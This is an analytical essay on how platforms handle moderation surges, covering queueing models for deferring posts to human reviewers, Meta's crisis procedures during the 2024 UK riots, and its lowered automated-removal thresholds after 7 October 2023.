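A platform also has to decide which posts enter the review queue, not just how to order them. Lykouris and Weng study this in a mathematical model of learning to defer, where software decides some cases and passes others to people. Time runs in short periods, with at most one new post in each. The software can detect a post's type, meaning features such as its format or the words it contains, but only a reviewer can tell whether that particular post is harmful. In each period of a post's lifetime, a harmful post causes a loss if it is up, and a harmless post causes a loss if it is down.

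The software makes three decisions:

1. It classifies each new post, removing it if posts of that type are harmful on balance and leaving it up otherwise.
2. It decides whether to admit the post to the review queue as well.
3. When a reviewer is available, it schedules one of the waiting posts for review.

For the second decision, Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that weighs the risk of an automatic mistake against the length of the queue. The software admits a post if

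β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

Here r is the expected loss per period under the better of the two automatic choices, ℓ is the post's lifetime, and Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The left side represents the loss a review could prevent, and the right side represents the delay that adding the post would cause for others. The constant β, which puts the two sides on the same scale, equals 1 ÷ √(K × L), where K is the number of types and L is the longest lifetime.

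If two types of post each have a lifetime of 10,000 periods and every mistake counts as a loss of 1 per period, β is about 0.0071. If half the posts of the first type are harmful, r is 0.5 and the left side is about 35, so the software keeps sending them to reviewers until more than 35 are waiting. If 95% of the second type are harmful, removing them all is wrong only 5% of the time, so r is 0.05 and the left side is about 3.5. The software then sends one to a reviewer only when three or fewer are waiting. In a surge, these queues fill up and the software stops adding to them until reviewers catch up, which a system with fixed thresholds would not do.

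To schedule reviews, the software multiplies the number of waiting posts of each type by the speed at which people can review that type. It then selects the oldest post of the type with the highest result.

Lykouris and Weng use an extreme case to show why a platform should keep some posts out of human review. One post arrives in every period, and reviewers can finish only half of them. Sending no posts to reviewers loses twice as much as the best plan. Sending every post loses at least a third more than the best plan, because the queue keeps growing and reviewers spend their time on posts whose lifetimes are nearly over.

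The main guarantee limits the rule's regret, which is its average extra loss per period compared with an ideal planner. This planner knows in advance how many posts will arrive and how many reviewers will be available. It also suffers no loss while an admitted post waits, provided that reviewers can finish the admitted posts within windows of at most w periods. Leaving out constant factors:

average regret ≤ w × √(K × L) + K

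The main term of this limit grows with the square root of how long posts stay relevant. If posts stay relevant 100 times longer, it grows only tenfold, while the regret of reviewing nothing or everything can grow a hundredfold. In one setting Lykouris and Weng describe, any fixed, non-random rule has a regret of at least √L ÷ 6, so none can avoid square-root growth. In their simulation of 500,000 periods, staffing repeatedly fell from nine reviewers to two. The rule's regret stayed close to zero, and five policies that ignored the length of the queue did much worse. They have not published a trial on a live platform.

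### Learning from late and selective reviews

The rule above assumes that the software already has an accurate estimate of how often each type of post is harmful. In a new event, the software has to build that estimate from reviewers' labels. Reviewers label a post only after it has waited in the queue, so a backlog delays the estimate, and posts that never enter the queue get no labels.

One standard approach is to use optimistic estimates of the value of reviewing types of post the software is uncertain about, so that more of them go to human reviewers. Lykouris and Weng show that this can still fail. In their example, half of the text posts are harmful, and the software already has an accurate estimate of that share. Videos start to arrive later, when many text posts are already waiting for review. 95% of the videos are harmful, but their lifetimes are only 1/96 as long as those of text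 posts, so even an optimistic estimate puts a low value on reviewing each one. The text queue stays longer than the video queue, so reviewers keep working on it and, with near certainty, never see a video. The software therefore gets no evidence that videos are harmful and leaves them all up.

Their remedy is to add a second queue for learning about uncertain types. When the software can't determine whether a type is harmful on balance, it places one post of that type in this queue, and the next available reviewer takes it ahead of everything else. The queue holds only one post at a time, which limits how much it delays ordinary reviews. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, this version soon identified the second type as harmful, while the purely optimistic version never had one reviewed.

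Learning adds further terms to the guarantee. The main one is roughly K × L ÷ √T, where T is the number of periods so far, so shrinking it to a tenth of its size takes 100 times as many periods. It is therefore largest at the start, which in a breaking event is when most people are watching.

Real platforms also have too many types of post to learn about each one separately. A third version of the method predicts harm from a post's features and groups types that take similar time to review, so a few labels on one type can guide decisions about similar ones.

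### Large language models and a congested queue

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a similar problem with a large language model in place of the classifier. The model answers each query and gives a confidence level, for example by generating 20 answers and counting how many agree. The system then either accepts the answer or sends the query to a human expert. Each wrong answer, each expert review and each query that waits counts against the system.

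The best policy in this setting compares the model's accuracy at a given confidence level with a threshold that depends on the backlog. It sends a query to an expert if

accuracy < 1 − (full cost of one more review ÷ cost of a wrong answer)

Each review makes later queries wait longer, so as the queue grows, an answer must be less likely to be right before the system sends it to experts. With the parameters used in the experiments, the system would send experts any answer less than 75% likely to be right if they could clear every query immediately. If they had only a 35% chance of completing a review in each round, that threshold would never exceed about 69%, and it would fall further with every query added to the queue.

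Lykouris and Weng's rule also sends fewer posts to people as the queue fills. The newer paper adds a way to test how far a model's confidence can be trusted while the system is running. The method starts with a deliberately low estimate of accuracy at each confidence level, so it sends posts to experts more often and collects the labels it needs. Its total regret grows in proportion to K × log T when the accuracies are clearly above or below the threshold, where K is now the number of confidence levels and T is the number of rounds. In the worst case, it grows roughly as √(K × T). Saketos and colleagues measure regret against the best policy facing the same queue, which is more realistic than measuring it against a planner whose posts lose nothing by waiting.

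Their experiments used mathematics and medical exam questions, not moderation. On the medical questions, one small model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 of its answers agreed, and a smaller one only 68%. Below full agreement, its confidence barely predicted accuracy. A system that took these confidence levels at face value had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning method. A platform that sends reviewers only the cases where a language model has low confidence could therefore miss many mistakes, unless reviewers also check some of the high-confidence answers.

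### Whether a sudden event breaks the models

Lykouris and Weng let the number of arrivals and the number of reviewers change over time, so their guarantee still holds if posts triple. But the guarantee is only of low regret, meaning that their method does nearly as well as a planner with the same staff. In the earlier example, even that planner would have 540,000 unreviewed posts after six hours, so the actual harm can be enormous even when regret is low.

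For their learning results, Lykouris and Weng make the stronger assumption that the share of harmful posts within each type stays the same. They leave changing patterns of harm for future work. A breaking event can change the share of harmful posts within minutes, which would make estimates based on earlier reviews inaccurate. The platform could treat the event as a new type, but the software would have to detect that it was new and would start with no labels.

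A surge conflicts more directly with the model used by Saketos and colleagues, which assumes that queries arrive independently from an unchanging mix and that the experts' capacity varies around a stable average. During an attack, arrivals jump, many posts are copies of one another, and the model's accuracy at a given confidence level may drop. Sending fewer cases to people as the backlog grows may still be sensible, but a threshold based on ordinary traffic would allow for too little congestion, and the regret guarantee would no longer apply.

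### Reviewers under pressure

Both papers also assume human reviewers are always right. A backlog gives managers a strong reason to ask for faster decisions. In the invented surge, reducing the time per post from 60 seconds to 51 would halve the clearing time, from 54 hours to 27. If the error rate rose from 5% to 8% as a result, reviewers would make 5,600 wrong decisions an hour instead of 3,000. Some of those errors would return to the queue as appeals, and others would become misleading training labels. The posts may also be harder than usual. Saketos and colleagues suggest that cases with uncertain model predictions may take experts longer, but they leave this for later work.

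Surges also change what reviewers see. A reviewer who normally sees three violent clips an hour might see 30 if footage of an attack fills the queue and the software puts the most severe posts first. So the order that best protects users can be the hardest on reviewers. Neither model includes the effect of this exposure on reviewers' health or on how many are fit to work the next day.

Health concerns also limit emergency staffing. When the pandemic kept reviewers out of their offices in 2020, Meta told Australia's online safety regulator that outsourced moderators could not view such material at home for health and safety reasons, according to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole*. If the same restriction applies during an attack, a platform can't ask off-duty reviewers to log in from home.

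### Reports that no person reads

Some posts never reach a reviewer even when a user reports them. In 2023, three years after the start of the pandemic, Facebook was still telling some users that it couldn't review their reports because of high volume. Meta told Axios that it decides which posts get human review partly by how serious a threat they pose and how many people are likely to see them. It declined to say how many reports no person reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether the message went to a small share of users or most of them.

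The Axios reporter had received this message after reporting anti-transgender comments on a personal post. Facebook replied that other comments broke no rule, and at first it removed none of them. After the reporter contacted the company's press office, it removed all but three. The removed comments included at least one that Facebook had said it was not reviewing. This is one person's experience, and few users can call the press office, but it shows that closer attention can reverse the outcome. Meta responded that rule-breaking content is extremely rare on its platforms overall. That kind of average would barely reflect abuse that few people see, no matter how much it affects the target.

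A more recent case began in November 2025, when a Facebook user posted a video, apparently AI-generated, in which a Labour councillor in Scotland seems to excuse rape by refugees. The councillor and another person reported it, but Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review. Both then appealed, and still no person reviewed it. The video and the photo album that contained it received more than 5,000 views. The other person took the case to the Oversight Board. On 17 September 2026, ten months after the video was posted, the Board ordered Meta to remove it (*AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*).

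An earlier human review might not have changed the result. A reviewer with a minute for each post would have faced the same question that later divided the Board. When the Board brought the case to Meta's attention, the company concluded that the video broke no rule and didn't need an AI label. The Board's majority disagreed because it saw the video as an attack on refugees as a group, while a minority saw it as political speech about the councillor's views.

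The lack of review is more worrying because the case did not arise from a breaking event, so Meta had no comparable surge to blame. An audience of 5,000 is large for a local councillor but small for Facebook, so a queue that heavily weights expected views will tend to put cases like hers near the back. In a surge, when thousands of posts about the attack are expected to get far more views, a false video of a local official giving evacuation advice could rank just as low, even if its few thousand viewers included everyone who needed the correct advice.

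## Who decides that an event is a crisis, and how quickly?

During a surge, a platform can move reviewers, issue new guidance, search for particular phrases or restrict comments. Before it does any of this, someone has to decide that ordinary procedures are no longer enough. At Meta, staff make that decision using several overlapping procedures, and the company does not publish the conditions for it. During the UK riots of 2024, Meta designated the country a high-risk location eight days after the attack that set off the riots, when they were nearly over.

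### Meta's crisis procedures

The best known of these procedures is the Crisis Policy Protocol, which Meta announced in August 2022 after a recommendation from the Oversight Board. According to Meta's short public description, *Crisis Policy Protocol* (2023), staff use it to assess risks of imminent harm on and off the platform and to choose a response. Meta consulted more than 50 outside experts while developing it. The description gives no criteria for activating the protocol, and Meta has told the Board that it won't publish the protocol as a separate policy because it considers the protocol a guide to using its existing rules.

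In its human rights report for 2024, Meta (2025) sets out the order of work. Staff first assess the situation offline. If they designate it a crisis, they look for risks on the platform and decide which measures to take:

- Policy measures include extra guidance for reviewers, for instance to withhold penalties from users who post graphic footage to draw attention to a conflict.
- Product measures change how the service works, for instance by letting only friends and family comment on a post.
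- People measures move staff to the problem.

Meta placed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and the conflict that followed at the highest level of its crisis protocol, and ran a dedicated team around the clock. After Meta designates a crisis, staff choose measures to fit the risks they see. The designation alone does not remove posts or change settings.

A Temporary High-Risk Location is a narrower tool that applies extra restrictions to certain violent content about a named place for a limited time. Meta may also search for such content more actively. According to Meta (2024), this designation draws on some of the same warning signs as the Crisis Policy Protocol but doesn't depend on it, so staff can use the designation before they activate the protocol. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, Meta used it before designating the fighting a crisis in 2025.

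Meta can also open an Integrity Product Operations Center, which brings together specialists from across the company to respond in real time. It sometimes opens one in advance, as with elections.

The remaining procedure, the Crisis Assessment Framework, belongs to the operations staff who run moderation day to day. Meta's *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024), a page that the company updated in June 2025, describes how a team for critical events compares what is happening in the outside world with signals from inside the company. It names three:

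1. how much reports from users or regulators have increased;
2. whether the standard detection tools are good enough to follow trends in the related content;
3. whether ordinary processes leave gaps in accurate and timely enforcement.

Meta says the result matches a designation under the Crisis Policy Protocol in nearly all cases. Its examples are the protests in Türkiye in March 2025 and the conflict between India and Pakistan over Kashmir that May. Meta launched the current version of the framework in the summer of 2024 but does not say whether staff were using it when the UK riots began that summer.

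All three signals can fail in the first hours. A rise in reports depends on users filing them, and nobody reported the Christchurch video while it was live. The other two depend on Meta knowing what its tools are missing, and enforcement figures will look normal if nobody checks the posts that software has cleared.

People outside the company can fill some of these gaps. Meta gives selected civil society groups, which it calls Trusted Partners, a direct channel for reporting harmful content and local trends. In its human rights report for 2025, Meta (2026) says their warnings about rising violence in eastern Congo led to the crisis designation. Meta had been monitoring that conflict since late 2021, so it had contacts and some prepared measures. It also says its preparations for Bangladesh's January 2024 election helped later that year, when student protests there met a violent crackdown.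 Platforms don't have that much time to prepare when a riot begins the day after a stabbing.

### Nine days of riots

On 29 July 2024 a British 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance workshop in Southport, in north-west England. Social media users soon gave him a false name and claimed he was a Muslim asylum seeker who had recently arrived by boat. Anti-immigration and anti-Muslim protests followed in 28 cities and towns, and many became riots. The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025), a decision on three Facebook posts, is the source for most of the dates here.

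| Date | Events in the UK | Posts on Facebook and Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2024 | Attack in Southport | |
| 30 July | Police dispute the rumours at noon; riots begin; a group throws bricks and petrol bombs at a mosque | |
| 31 July | Violence spreads | One user calls for people to smash mosques and burn buildings where migrants live; another shares an image of four Muslim men chasing a toddler |
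| 1 August | A judge lifts the attacker's anonymity | Earliest possible date for the Crisis Policy Protocol, which Meta activated "in August" |
| 4 August | Riots continue | A user shares an image of a giant man chasing Muslims, with a time and place to gather |
| 6 August | | Meta designates the whole UK a Temporary High-Risk Location |
| 7 August | Riots end | |
| 20 August | | The high-risk designation ends |
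| 3 December | | The Board announces the three cases |

The high-risk designation therefore covered only the last two of the nine days of rioting. Meta activated the Crisis Policy Protocol sometime between three and eight days after the attack. It did not open an Integrity Product Operations Center.

Meta's own account suggests a faster response. In a February 2025 letter to UK ministers, Meta (2025) wrote that it had quickly set up an internal working group on the stabbing, with staff from content policy, operations and law enforcement outreach. It also mentioned the crisis designation and said it had sent updates to the government and to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. The letter does not give dates for the working group or the designation. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can have a team following an event for days before it changes how it treats posts.

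The Board concluded that Meta had acted too late. It argued that crisis measures would have helped most in the hours and days just after the attack, when the false claims were spreading and people were using social media to organise violence.

Users reported all three posts as hate speech or incitement, but Meta's software found no violation in any of them. The users appealed, and software confirmed each decision. Software made all six decisions while rioters were attacking mosques and hotels that housed asylum seekers. Nobody at Meta looked at the posts until the Board selected the cases, which it announced about four months after the riots.

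The Board gives no exact view counts, but one of the posts had fewer than 1,000 views and the other two had more. If all three counts were modest, a review queue that prioritises widely seen posts would have ranked them low. But the first post should have been easy to recognise. The Digital Speech Lab's *Public Comment for Oversight Board case on Posts Supporting UK Riots*, a submission by three academics, argues that it was not a borderline case and that Meta needed to find out why its software missed it. Facebook could plausibly blame a shortage of training examples for missing the Christchurch video, but that explanation is much weaker for a post that called in plain English for people to set buildings on fire.

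### Would an earlier designation have removed the posts?

Meta would have had to act within two days of the attack to have measures in place before the first two posts appeared. Even then, the temporary high-risk designation alone might have made no difference. Under it, Meta removed calls to bring weapons to any location in the UK and calls to force entry into high-risk locations. The text post already broke a permanent rule against inciting violence, and neither image explicitly made a call that the designation covered.

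The Board suggested two crisis measures that had a better chance of working: searching for particular keywords and hashtags, and assigning regional specialists to explain the context to at-scale reviewers. The giant-man image carried the hashtag "EnoughIsEnough", which people had used to organise earlier riots, so a search could have found it on 4 August, although a reviewer would still have needed to know what to do with it.

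### Why Meta kept two posts up after human review

When people at Meta finally examined the posts, they removed the text post and kept both images. They had far more time than a front-line reviewer has and knew how the riots had unfolded, but they reached the same decision as the software on the images.

The first image showed a huge, angry white man in a Union Jack T-shirt chasing several smaller Muslim men. Text over it gave a time and place to gather in Newcastle on 10 August, and the caption read "Here we go again." Meta said that it contained no threat or target. The Oversight Board's *New Cases Involve Posts Shared in Support of the UK Riots* reports Meta's explanation that it gives speech the greatest protection during protests. The Board replied that the picture, caption, hashtag and meeting place together amounted to a clear call for more violence.

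Meta already had a rule for this sort of post. As the Digital Speech Lab pointed out, Meta's violence policy covers coded threats if a post has both a threat signal, such as encouraging others to join in violence, and a contextual signal, such as confirmation from local experts that the statement could lead to imminent violence. The riots in early August 2024 made that risk obvious, but a reviewer with about a minute for each post could hardly establish it alone. Someone had to tell reviewers across the company that, for the time being, posts advertising these gatherings with violent imagery met the condition.

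The other image showed four bearded Muslim men, one with a knife, running after a crying toddler outside the Houses of Parliament while a plane flew towards Big Ben. Meta's rules prohibited calling a religious group violent criminals, but at the time they allowed statements about what particular members had done. Meta decided the image referred to the man or men whom rumours had wrongly blamed for the Southport attack. The Board found this implausible because the real attacker had acted alone, his victims were girls, and the attack had nothing to do with London or planes. The Digital Speech Lab objected that no picture can show every member of a group, so a rule that requires a claim about the whole group would let almost any hateful picture through.

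The Board suspected that reviewers, and even Meta's policy staff, were using a checklist written mainly for text. Checklists help thousands of reviewers treat similar posts alike. If reviewers could infer a threat from the general mood, they might also remove notices for peaceful marches in the same towns. The Board accepted that "Enough Is Enough" could be a non-violent political statement in another setting.

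For these two posts, Meta would have needed better guidance as well as an earlier start. Had it activated its protocol on 30 July and asked specialists to guide the at-scale reviewers, the specialists might well have told them to leave both images up, as the company's experts did months later.

### The Board's recommendations and Meta's replies

The April 2025 decision included two recommendations on crisis procedures. First, Meta should identify core criteria that are enough to activate the Crisis Policy Protocol immediately, in addition to the existing list of conditions, which may or may not lead to activation. Second, Meta should send posts likely to lead to imminent violence to in-house reviewers, who would then give at-scale reviewers time-limited guidance, including on images. Meta has to respond to such recommendations but does not have to accept them.

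*H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) introduced Meta's later progress report on 19 March 2026. The progress report's appendix gives the position on each recommendation, including a related one about images.

| The Board's recommendation | Meta's reply in June 2025 | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Core criteria that activate the protocol immediately | Assessing feasibility | No further action |
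| In-house review of dangerous posts, with guidance for at-scale reviewers | Implementing in part | In progress |
| Clear criteria for images that accuse a group of serious crimes | Assessing feasibility | Still assessing |

On the first recommendation, Meta wrote that it did not expect to add criteria for immediate activation. It argued that the current protocol balances speed with a consistent global response and leaves room to adapt as conditions change. On the second, it had finished central instructions for in-house staff to tell at-scale reviewers to escalate certain content during a crisis, including images that could lead to imminent violence. It planned to share the documents with the Board confidentially, so outsiders won't be able to judge them.

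Those instructions take effect when an at-scale reviewer sees a dangerous post and passes it on, but none of the three UK posts reached an at-scale reviewer. To catch posts like these, Meta would also have to change which posts its software sends to human reviewers, and its update describes no such change. During a crisis, the software could, for example, send them every reported post from the affected country that mentions a likely target, even if a classifier has cleared it.

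Guidance for images is also unfinished. Reviewers can escalate a picture more quickly and still get the wrong answer if the specialists have not agreed on how to decide whether it accuses a whole group.

### Automatic triggers and discretion

The UK case supports using a trigger. By the evening of 30 July, three children were dead, false rumours blamed a Muslim migrant, and a crowd had attacked a mosque. If a rule had activated the protocol whenever people attacked a religious site after rumours blamed a killing on a follower of that religion, it would have applied that day, a week before the high-risk designation.

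But it is easy to write such a rule afterwards. It would also have to work for the many tense events that come to nothing, and neither Meta nor the Board has published a count of those. A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the chance that an event will become a serious crisis, B the harm that early activation would prevent if it does, and C the cost of activating for nothing. Early activation is worthwhile if

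p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (B + C)

If a missed crisis does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, Meta should activate its crisis protocol once the chance of a crisis passes 10%. If the two do equal harm, it should wait until a crisis is more likely than not.

The disagreement over automatic activation of Meta's crisis protocol is largely about how much harm a false alarm would do, which depends on what activation triggers. If specialists meet, start watching certain keywords and alert reviewers, a false alarm wastes some staff time. If Meta also starts removing posts about protests across a whole country, a false alarm harms people who had nothing to do with violence. By Meta's own description, activation leads first to an assessment, and staff then choose measures that match the risks. This weakens Meta's argument about flexibility, because it could start the assessment automatically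 and still decide each measure case by case.

Staff time is a constraint, but perhaps a modest one. Suppose a trigger applied 300 times a year worldwide and only 15 of those events became serious. If each of the 285 false alarms, more than one every working day, took five people a day to assess, the total would be 1,425 working days, or about six full-time employees, which Meta could afford. The greater danger is that after hundreds of false alarms, the team starts to treat each new alarm as routine.

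Discretion over what counts as a crisis is most valuable when a government has an interest in the decision. Meta activated its crisis protocol twice during mass demonstrations in Georgia in 2024, and says it refused official requests to remove protest content when they were inconsistent with human rights standards. If declaring a state of emergency triggered the protocol, such a government could use a declaration to start crisis measures against its own critics. Triggers based on physical events, such as deaths or attacks on places of worship, would be harder to exploit.

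Restrictive rules can also be wrong, and applying them sooner would spread their effects sooner. In a case about the conflict in Syria, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's removal of two posts. The Board noted that Meta's rules allowed calls for violence against armed groups on its list but prohibited them against regular armies, regardless of either side's conduct. It warned that the resulting gaps in information may have put users at risk, and asked Meta to add a measure to the protocol to correct such imbalances. Meta has said that in 2026 it will work on identifying accounts likely to face wrongful enforcement during politically sensitive events.

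However, discretion depends on who happens to be paying attention, and outsiders can do little to check it. Meta gives only the month for its two activations for Georgia (March and December 2024) and only the year for its designation for Congo (2025). Unless they know which day each event escalated and which day Meta responded, outsiders cannot tell whether the UK delay was unusual.

The evidence favors dividing the decision between automatic triggers and staff over leaving it entirely to either. Steps that are easy to take and reverse, such as calling in specialists and sending more reported posts to human reviewers, could start automatically. Staff would still decide whether to remove content that is normally allowed. Starting the automatic steps on 30 July 2024 would have given the text post a much better chance of reaching a reviewer the next day, without committing Meta to any new restriction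 on protest.

### A shared protocol for attack footage

Some technology companies already share a narrower trigger. Meta takes part in the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. After the Christchurch attack, the forum's members created the Content Incident Protocol for attack footage that the perpetrator or an accomplice has recorded and that is spreading online. The companies ran the process themselves in 2019, before the forum became an independent organisation, but the forum's staff now decide whether to activate the protocol.

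When the protocol is active, members alert one another and add digital fingerprints of the footage, called hashes, to a shared database without sharing the videos themselves. Each company decides under its own rules whether to remove a match. One company's discovery can therefore help the others block copies, which was the part of the Christchurch response that worked best.

The first activation came on 9 October 2019, after a gunman tried to force his way into a synagogue in Halle, Germany, on Yom Kippur. He killed two people nearby and broadcast the attack on Twitch, a live-streaming service. Twitch said that about five people watched the broadcast live and about 2,200 watched the recording in the 30 minutes before the company removed it. Any of these viewers could have saved a copy before there was a hash to share.

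Twitch acted much faster on 14 May 2022, when a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. It said it had ended his broadcast less than two minutes after the violence began. The forum activated its protocol the same day. But someone had recorded the stream, and a copy on another site, Streamable, received more than three million views before its removal. Shared hashes help only on services that check uploads against them, and altered copies can go undetected, as they did after Christchurch. Users can also post a link to a video hosted elsewhere without uploading a file for the software to check.

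The forum's decision is easier than the one Meta faced in the UK, because staff can check whether an attacker's video exists and whether people are sharing it. The Southport attacker left no such video. The harm came from rumours and calls to gather, which people could phrase or illustrate in many different ways. Hashes would have matched exact copies of the two images, but only after someone had decided they broke a rule.

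Meta's conduct shows the same contrast. In its letter to ministers, Meta said that it "immediately" designated another attack, a stabbing at a church in Sydney, told at-scale reviewers to remove footage of the moment of the attack, and added the video to a matching bank to block further uploads. This is the company's own account, and it gives no times. In Sydney, though, staff had a known video and an existing rule to apply to it, while in the UK they had to judge whether a week of angry posts was helping to cause violence.

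## What happens when automated removal is turned up or left on its own?

A platform that is short of reviewers during a crisis can lower its confidence thresholds for automated removal, so that software removes posts it would otherwise have left up or sent to a person. This requires no new staff and can cover a whole country at once. Meta lowered its thresholds after the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. YouTube and Facebook faced a related choice in March 2020, when they sent their reviewers home because of the pandemic and had to decide how much to leave to software alone.

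### What a lower threshold changes

Take a million posts, of which 20,000 break a rule:

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Rightly removed | 9,000 | 16,000 |
| Wrongly removed | 1,000 | 14,000 |
| Harmful posts left up | 11,000 | 4,000 |
| Precision | 90% | 53% |
| Recall | 45% | 80% |

The lower threshold catches 7,000 more harmful posts but wrongly removes 13,000 others, so only 35% of the 20,000 additional removals are correct. The overall precision of 53% makes the lower threshold look better than it is, because it also counts the 10,000 posts that the software would have removed anyway.

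Whether the lower threshold is worth using depends on the rule being enforced. It does less harm overall if leaving up a harmful post is at least 1.9 times as bad as removing a permitted one (13,000 ÷ 7,000). That is probably true for calls to attack a named building, but it may not be for graphic footage, which witnesses and reporters also post. A warning screen or a demotion harms the user less than a removal does, so a platform can reasonably apply either at a lower score.

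Reviewers could improve on both thresholds by checking the 20,000 posts between them. At 60 posts an hour, that takes 333 hours of work, or 20 minutes for 1,000 reviewers. That's feasible on an ordinary day, but in the six-hour surge described earlier, the same reviewers were already falling behind by 90,000 posts an hour.

### Meta's thresholds after 7 October 2023

Meta removed or labelled as disturbing more than 795,000 Hebrew and Arabic posts and other items in the three days after the attack, according to L'Orient Today's *Meta takes steps to remove Hamas-related disinformation*. The company lowered the thresholds for its rules on graphic content, hate speech, incitement to violence, and bullying. The change applied to posts from Israel and Gaza in every language, the Oversight Board reported that December. Meta also changed what its ranking systems promoted, lowering the threshold for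 keeping "potentially violating and borderline content" from spreading through its services, according to Reuters' *Meta says it’s stepping up misinformation enforcement during Israel-Hamas war* (2023).

The Board did not publish the thresholds, but a Wall Street Journal investigation, *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), gave some figures for Instagram comments. According to the summary of that investigation in Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, Meta's filters had acted on comments with at least an 80% risk of being offensive, and managers lowered the threshold to 40% for several countries in the region. Hostile comments kept appearing from the Palestinian territories, so Meta lowered the threshold to 25% there.

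If those scores had been accurate probabilities, a comment just above the new cut-off would have had almost a three-in-four chance of being allowed under Meta's rules. But they may not have been accurate, because according to the Journal's investigation, Meta's tools had trouble with the Palestinian dialect of Arabic and in some cases lacked enough Hebrew data to work well. Employees objected on an internal forum for Muslim staff, because Meta had publicly promised to apply its rules equally around the world.

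A Meta spokesperson answered that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules. But a higher rate of violations would lead to more removals even at the same threshold. It could justify a lower threshold if the software was scoring harmful comments in the dialect too low, which is plausible. The software could equally have been scoring harmless comments too high, in which case the lower threshold would have removed even more of them. Meta could have checked by having Palestinian Arabic speakers label a sample of comments that scored between 25% and 40%.

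### The hospital video

In the second week of November 2023, an Instagram user posted a video of the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. It showed injured and apparently lifeless people, including children, one with a severe head wound. The caption, in Arabic and English, blamed the Israeli army and tagged human rights and news organisations.

A classifier removed the video under the rule on graphic content, which at the time banned footage of visible internal organs outside medical settings. The user appealed, but according to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital*, Meta's systems rejected the appeal automatically because the classifier had given the video a high score. No person took part in either decision, and the appeal, which was supposed to test whether the classifier was right, relied on the classifier's own score.

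When the Board selected the case, Meta staff could not tell whether the video showed internal organs. They concluded that it was borderline and should have stayed up. Even if organs were visible, they said, it should only have received a warning screen, because the user had posted it to draw attention to the suffering. Reviewers did not have that option under the written rule, although the rule's stated purpose was to allow graphic footage that people share to condemn abuses. The Board added that Meta's software did not seem able to apply a warning screen based on a caption like this one, and might not have been able to send the video to a human reviewer either.

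The Board suggested that the lower threshold may have contributed to the removal, but a score high enough to reject an appeal might also have been high enough to remove the video under the old threshold. The case is therefore better evidence against letting a classifier decide appeals than against lowering thresholds. Meta has continued to close appeals this way. In a later decision on three posts, the Board found that users had asked Meta to remove the posts and that an automated tool had closed every appeal without human review.

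### The hostage video

The other video showed a woman pleading for her life as Hamas attackers drove her away on a motorbike on 7 October. A Facebook user posted it about a week later, with a caption urging people to watch it to understand the horror of that day. Meta's software removed it too. Specialists at Meta had added the footage to a matching bank, so the software removed the copy as it was set up to do, rather than because a classifier had misjudged it.

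Meta had designated the attack as terrorism, and its rules then banned any footage of the moment of attack on visible victims, even if the person sharing it condemned the attack. The company said it enforced this strictly to protect the hostages' dignity and because such videos were being used to celebrate Hamas. On 13 October it also announced that it would temporarily remove any content that clearly identified a hostage.

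Within days, people were sharing the footage for different reasons. Families organised a campaign for the hostages' release during the first week, and the family of the woman in the video used this footage in it. From about 16 October, the Israeli government showed compilations to journalists. The videos were also evidence against claims, then spreading, that the atrocities had never happened. Matching software could not distinguish a plea for a hostage's life from the propaganda Meta had banned, because both used the same file.

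Meta noticed the change and made an exception on or around 20 October, allowing kidnapping footage behind a warning screen if the person posting it was condemning the attack, reporting on it, raising awareness or calling for a release. For almost four weeks, the exception covered only accounts on Meta's cross-check list, which guarantees selected users extra human review. Someone had to judge whether each post condemned the attack or celebrated it, and Meta was unsure it had enough reviewers to do this for everyone. A shortage of reviewers, which is a common reason for increasing automated removal, therefore also delayed its reduction. Meta extended the exception to all accounts on 16 November, for new posts only, and announced it publicly on 5 December.

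In *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, the Oversight Board accepted the original ban but criticised the delay in relaxing it. The Board also objected to giving accounts on Meta's cross-check list more permissive rules than everyone else, because Meta had always described cross-check as a way to prevent mistakes.

### Meta's case for removing too much

Meta told the Board that it had lowered its thresholds to put safety first, accepting more wrongful removals so that less harmful material would get past its software and overstretched reviewers. This argument was strong in the first week, when Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad were broadcasting videos of hostages and many people feared that live executions would follow. Removing a witness's video by mistake is serious, but a platform can restore it later, whereas it can't undo the broadcast of a killing to the victim's family. The Board found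 the initial ban on hostage footage necessary and proportionate, partly because international humanitarian law protects hostages from public curiosity.

Meta also reduced the harm from mistaken removals by withholding strikes, the penalties that can lead to suspension, from users whose posts it removed automatically because they matched a bank. This protected their accounts, but other people still couldn't watch the videos removed by mistake.

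By the time of the hospital video, the balance had shifted towards leaving content up. The Board pointed out that nobody was using social media to broadcast atrocities from Gaza as the attackers had on 7 October. Journalists had little access to the territory and internet connections kept failing, so residents' footage was harder to replace. Removing it could deprive people there of information they needed to stay safe. Yet on 11 December, 65 days after the attack, Meta still had not restored its earlier thresholds. A temporary measure with no end date needs regular checks on whether the original reason still holds, but the two decisions mention no date on which Meta planned to review this one.

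### Restored but not recommended

Meta restored both videos behind warning screens after the Board selected the cases. It hid them from users under 18 and excluded them from recommendations to adults. The Board approved the warning screens but objected to the exclusion from recommendations. It argued that a warning screen lets adults choose whether to watch, while excluding a video from recommendations reduces the number who are offered that choice. It considered this disproportionate for posts that only adults could see and that users had shared to inform people about a war.

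There is a reasonable argument for keeping such videos out of recommendations. People who follow an account have chosen to see its posts, but a recommendation can show a video of dying children to someone looking for recipes, even if a grey screen covers it at first. However, the restriction reduces the audience of people with few followers much more than that of established news organisations. A resident who has never posted news before, for example, would have reached nearly all of their audience through recommendations.

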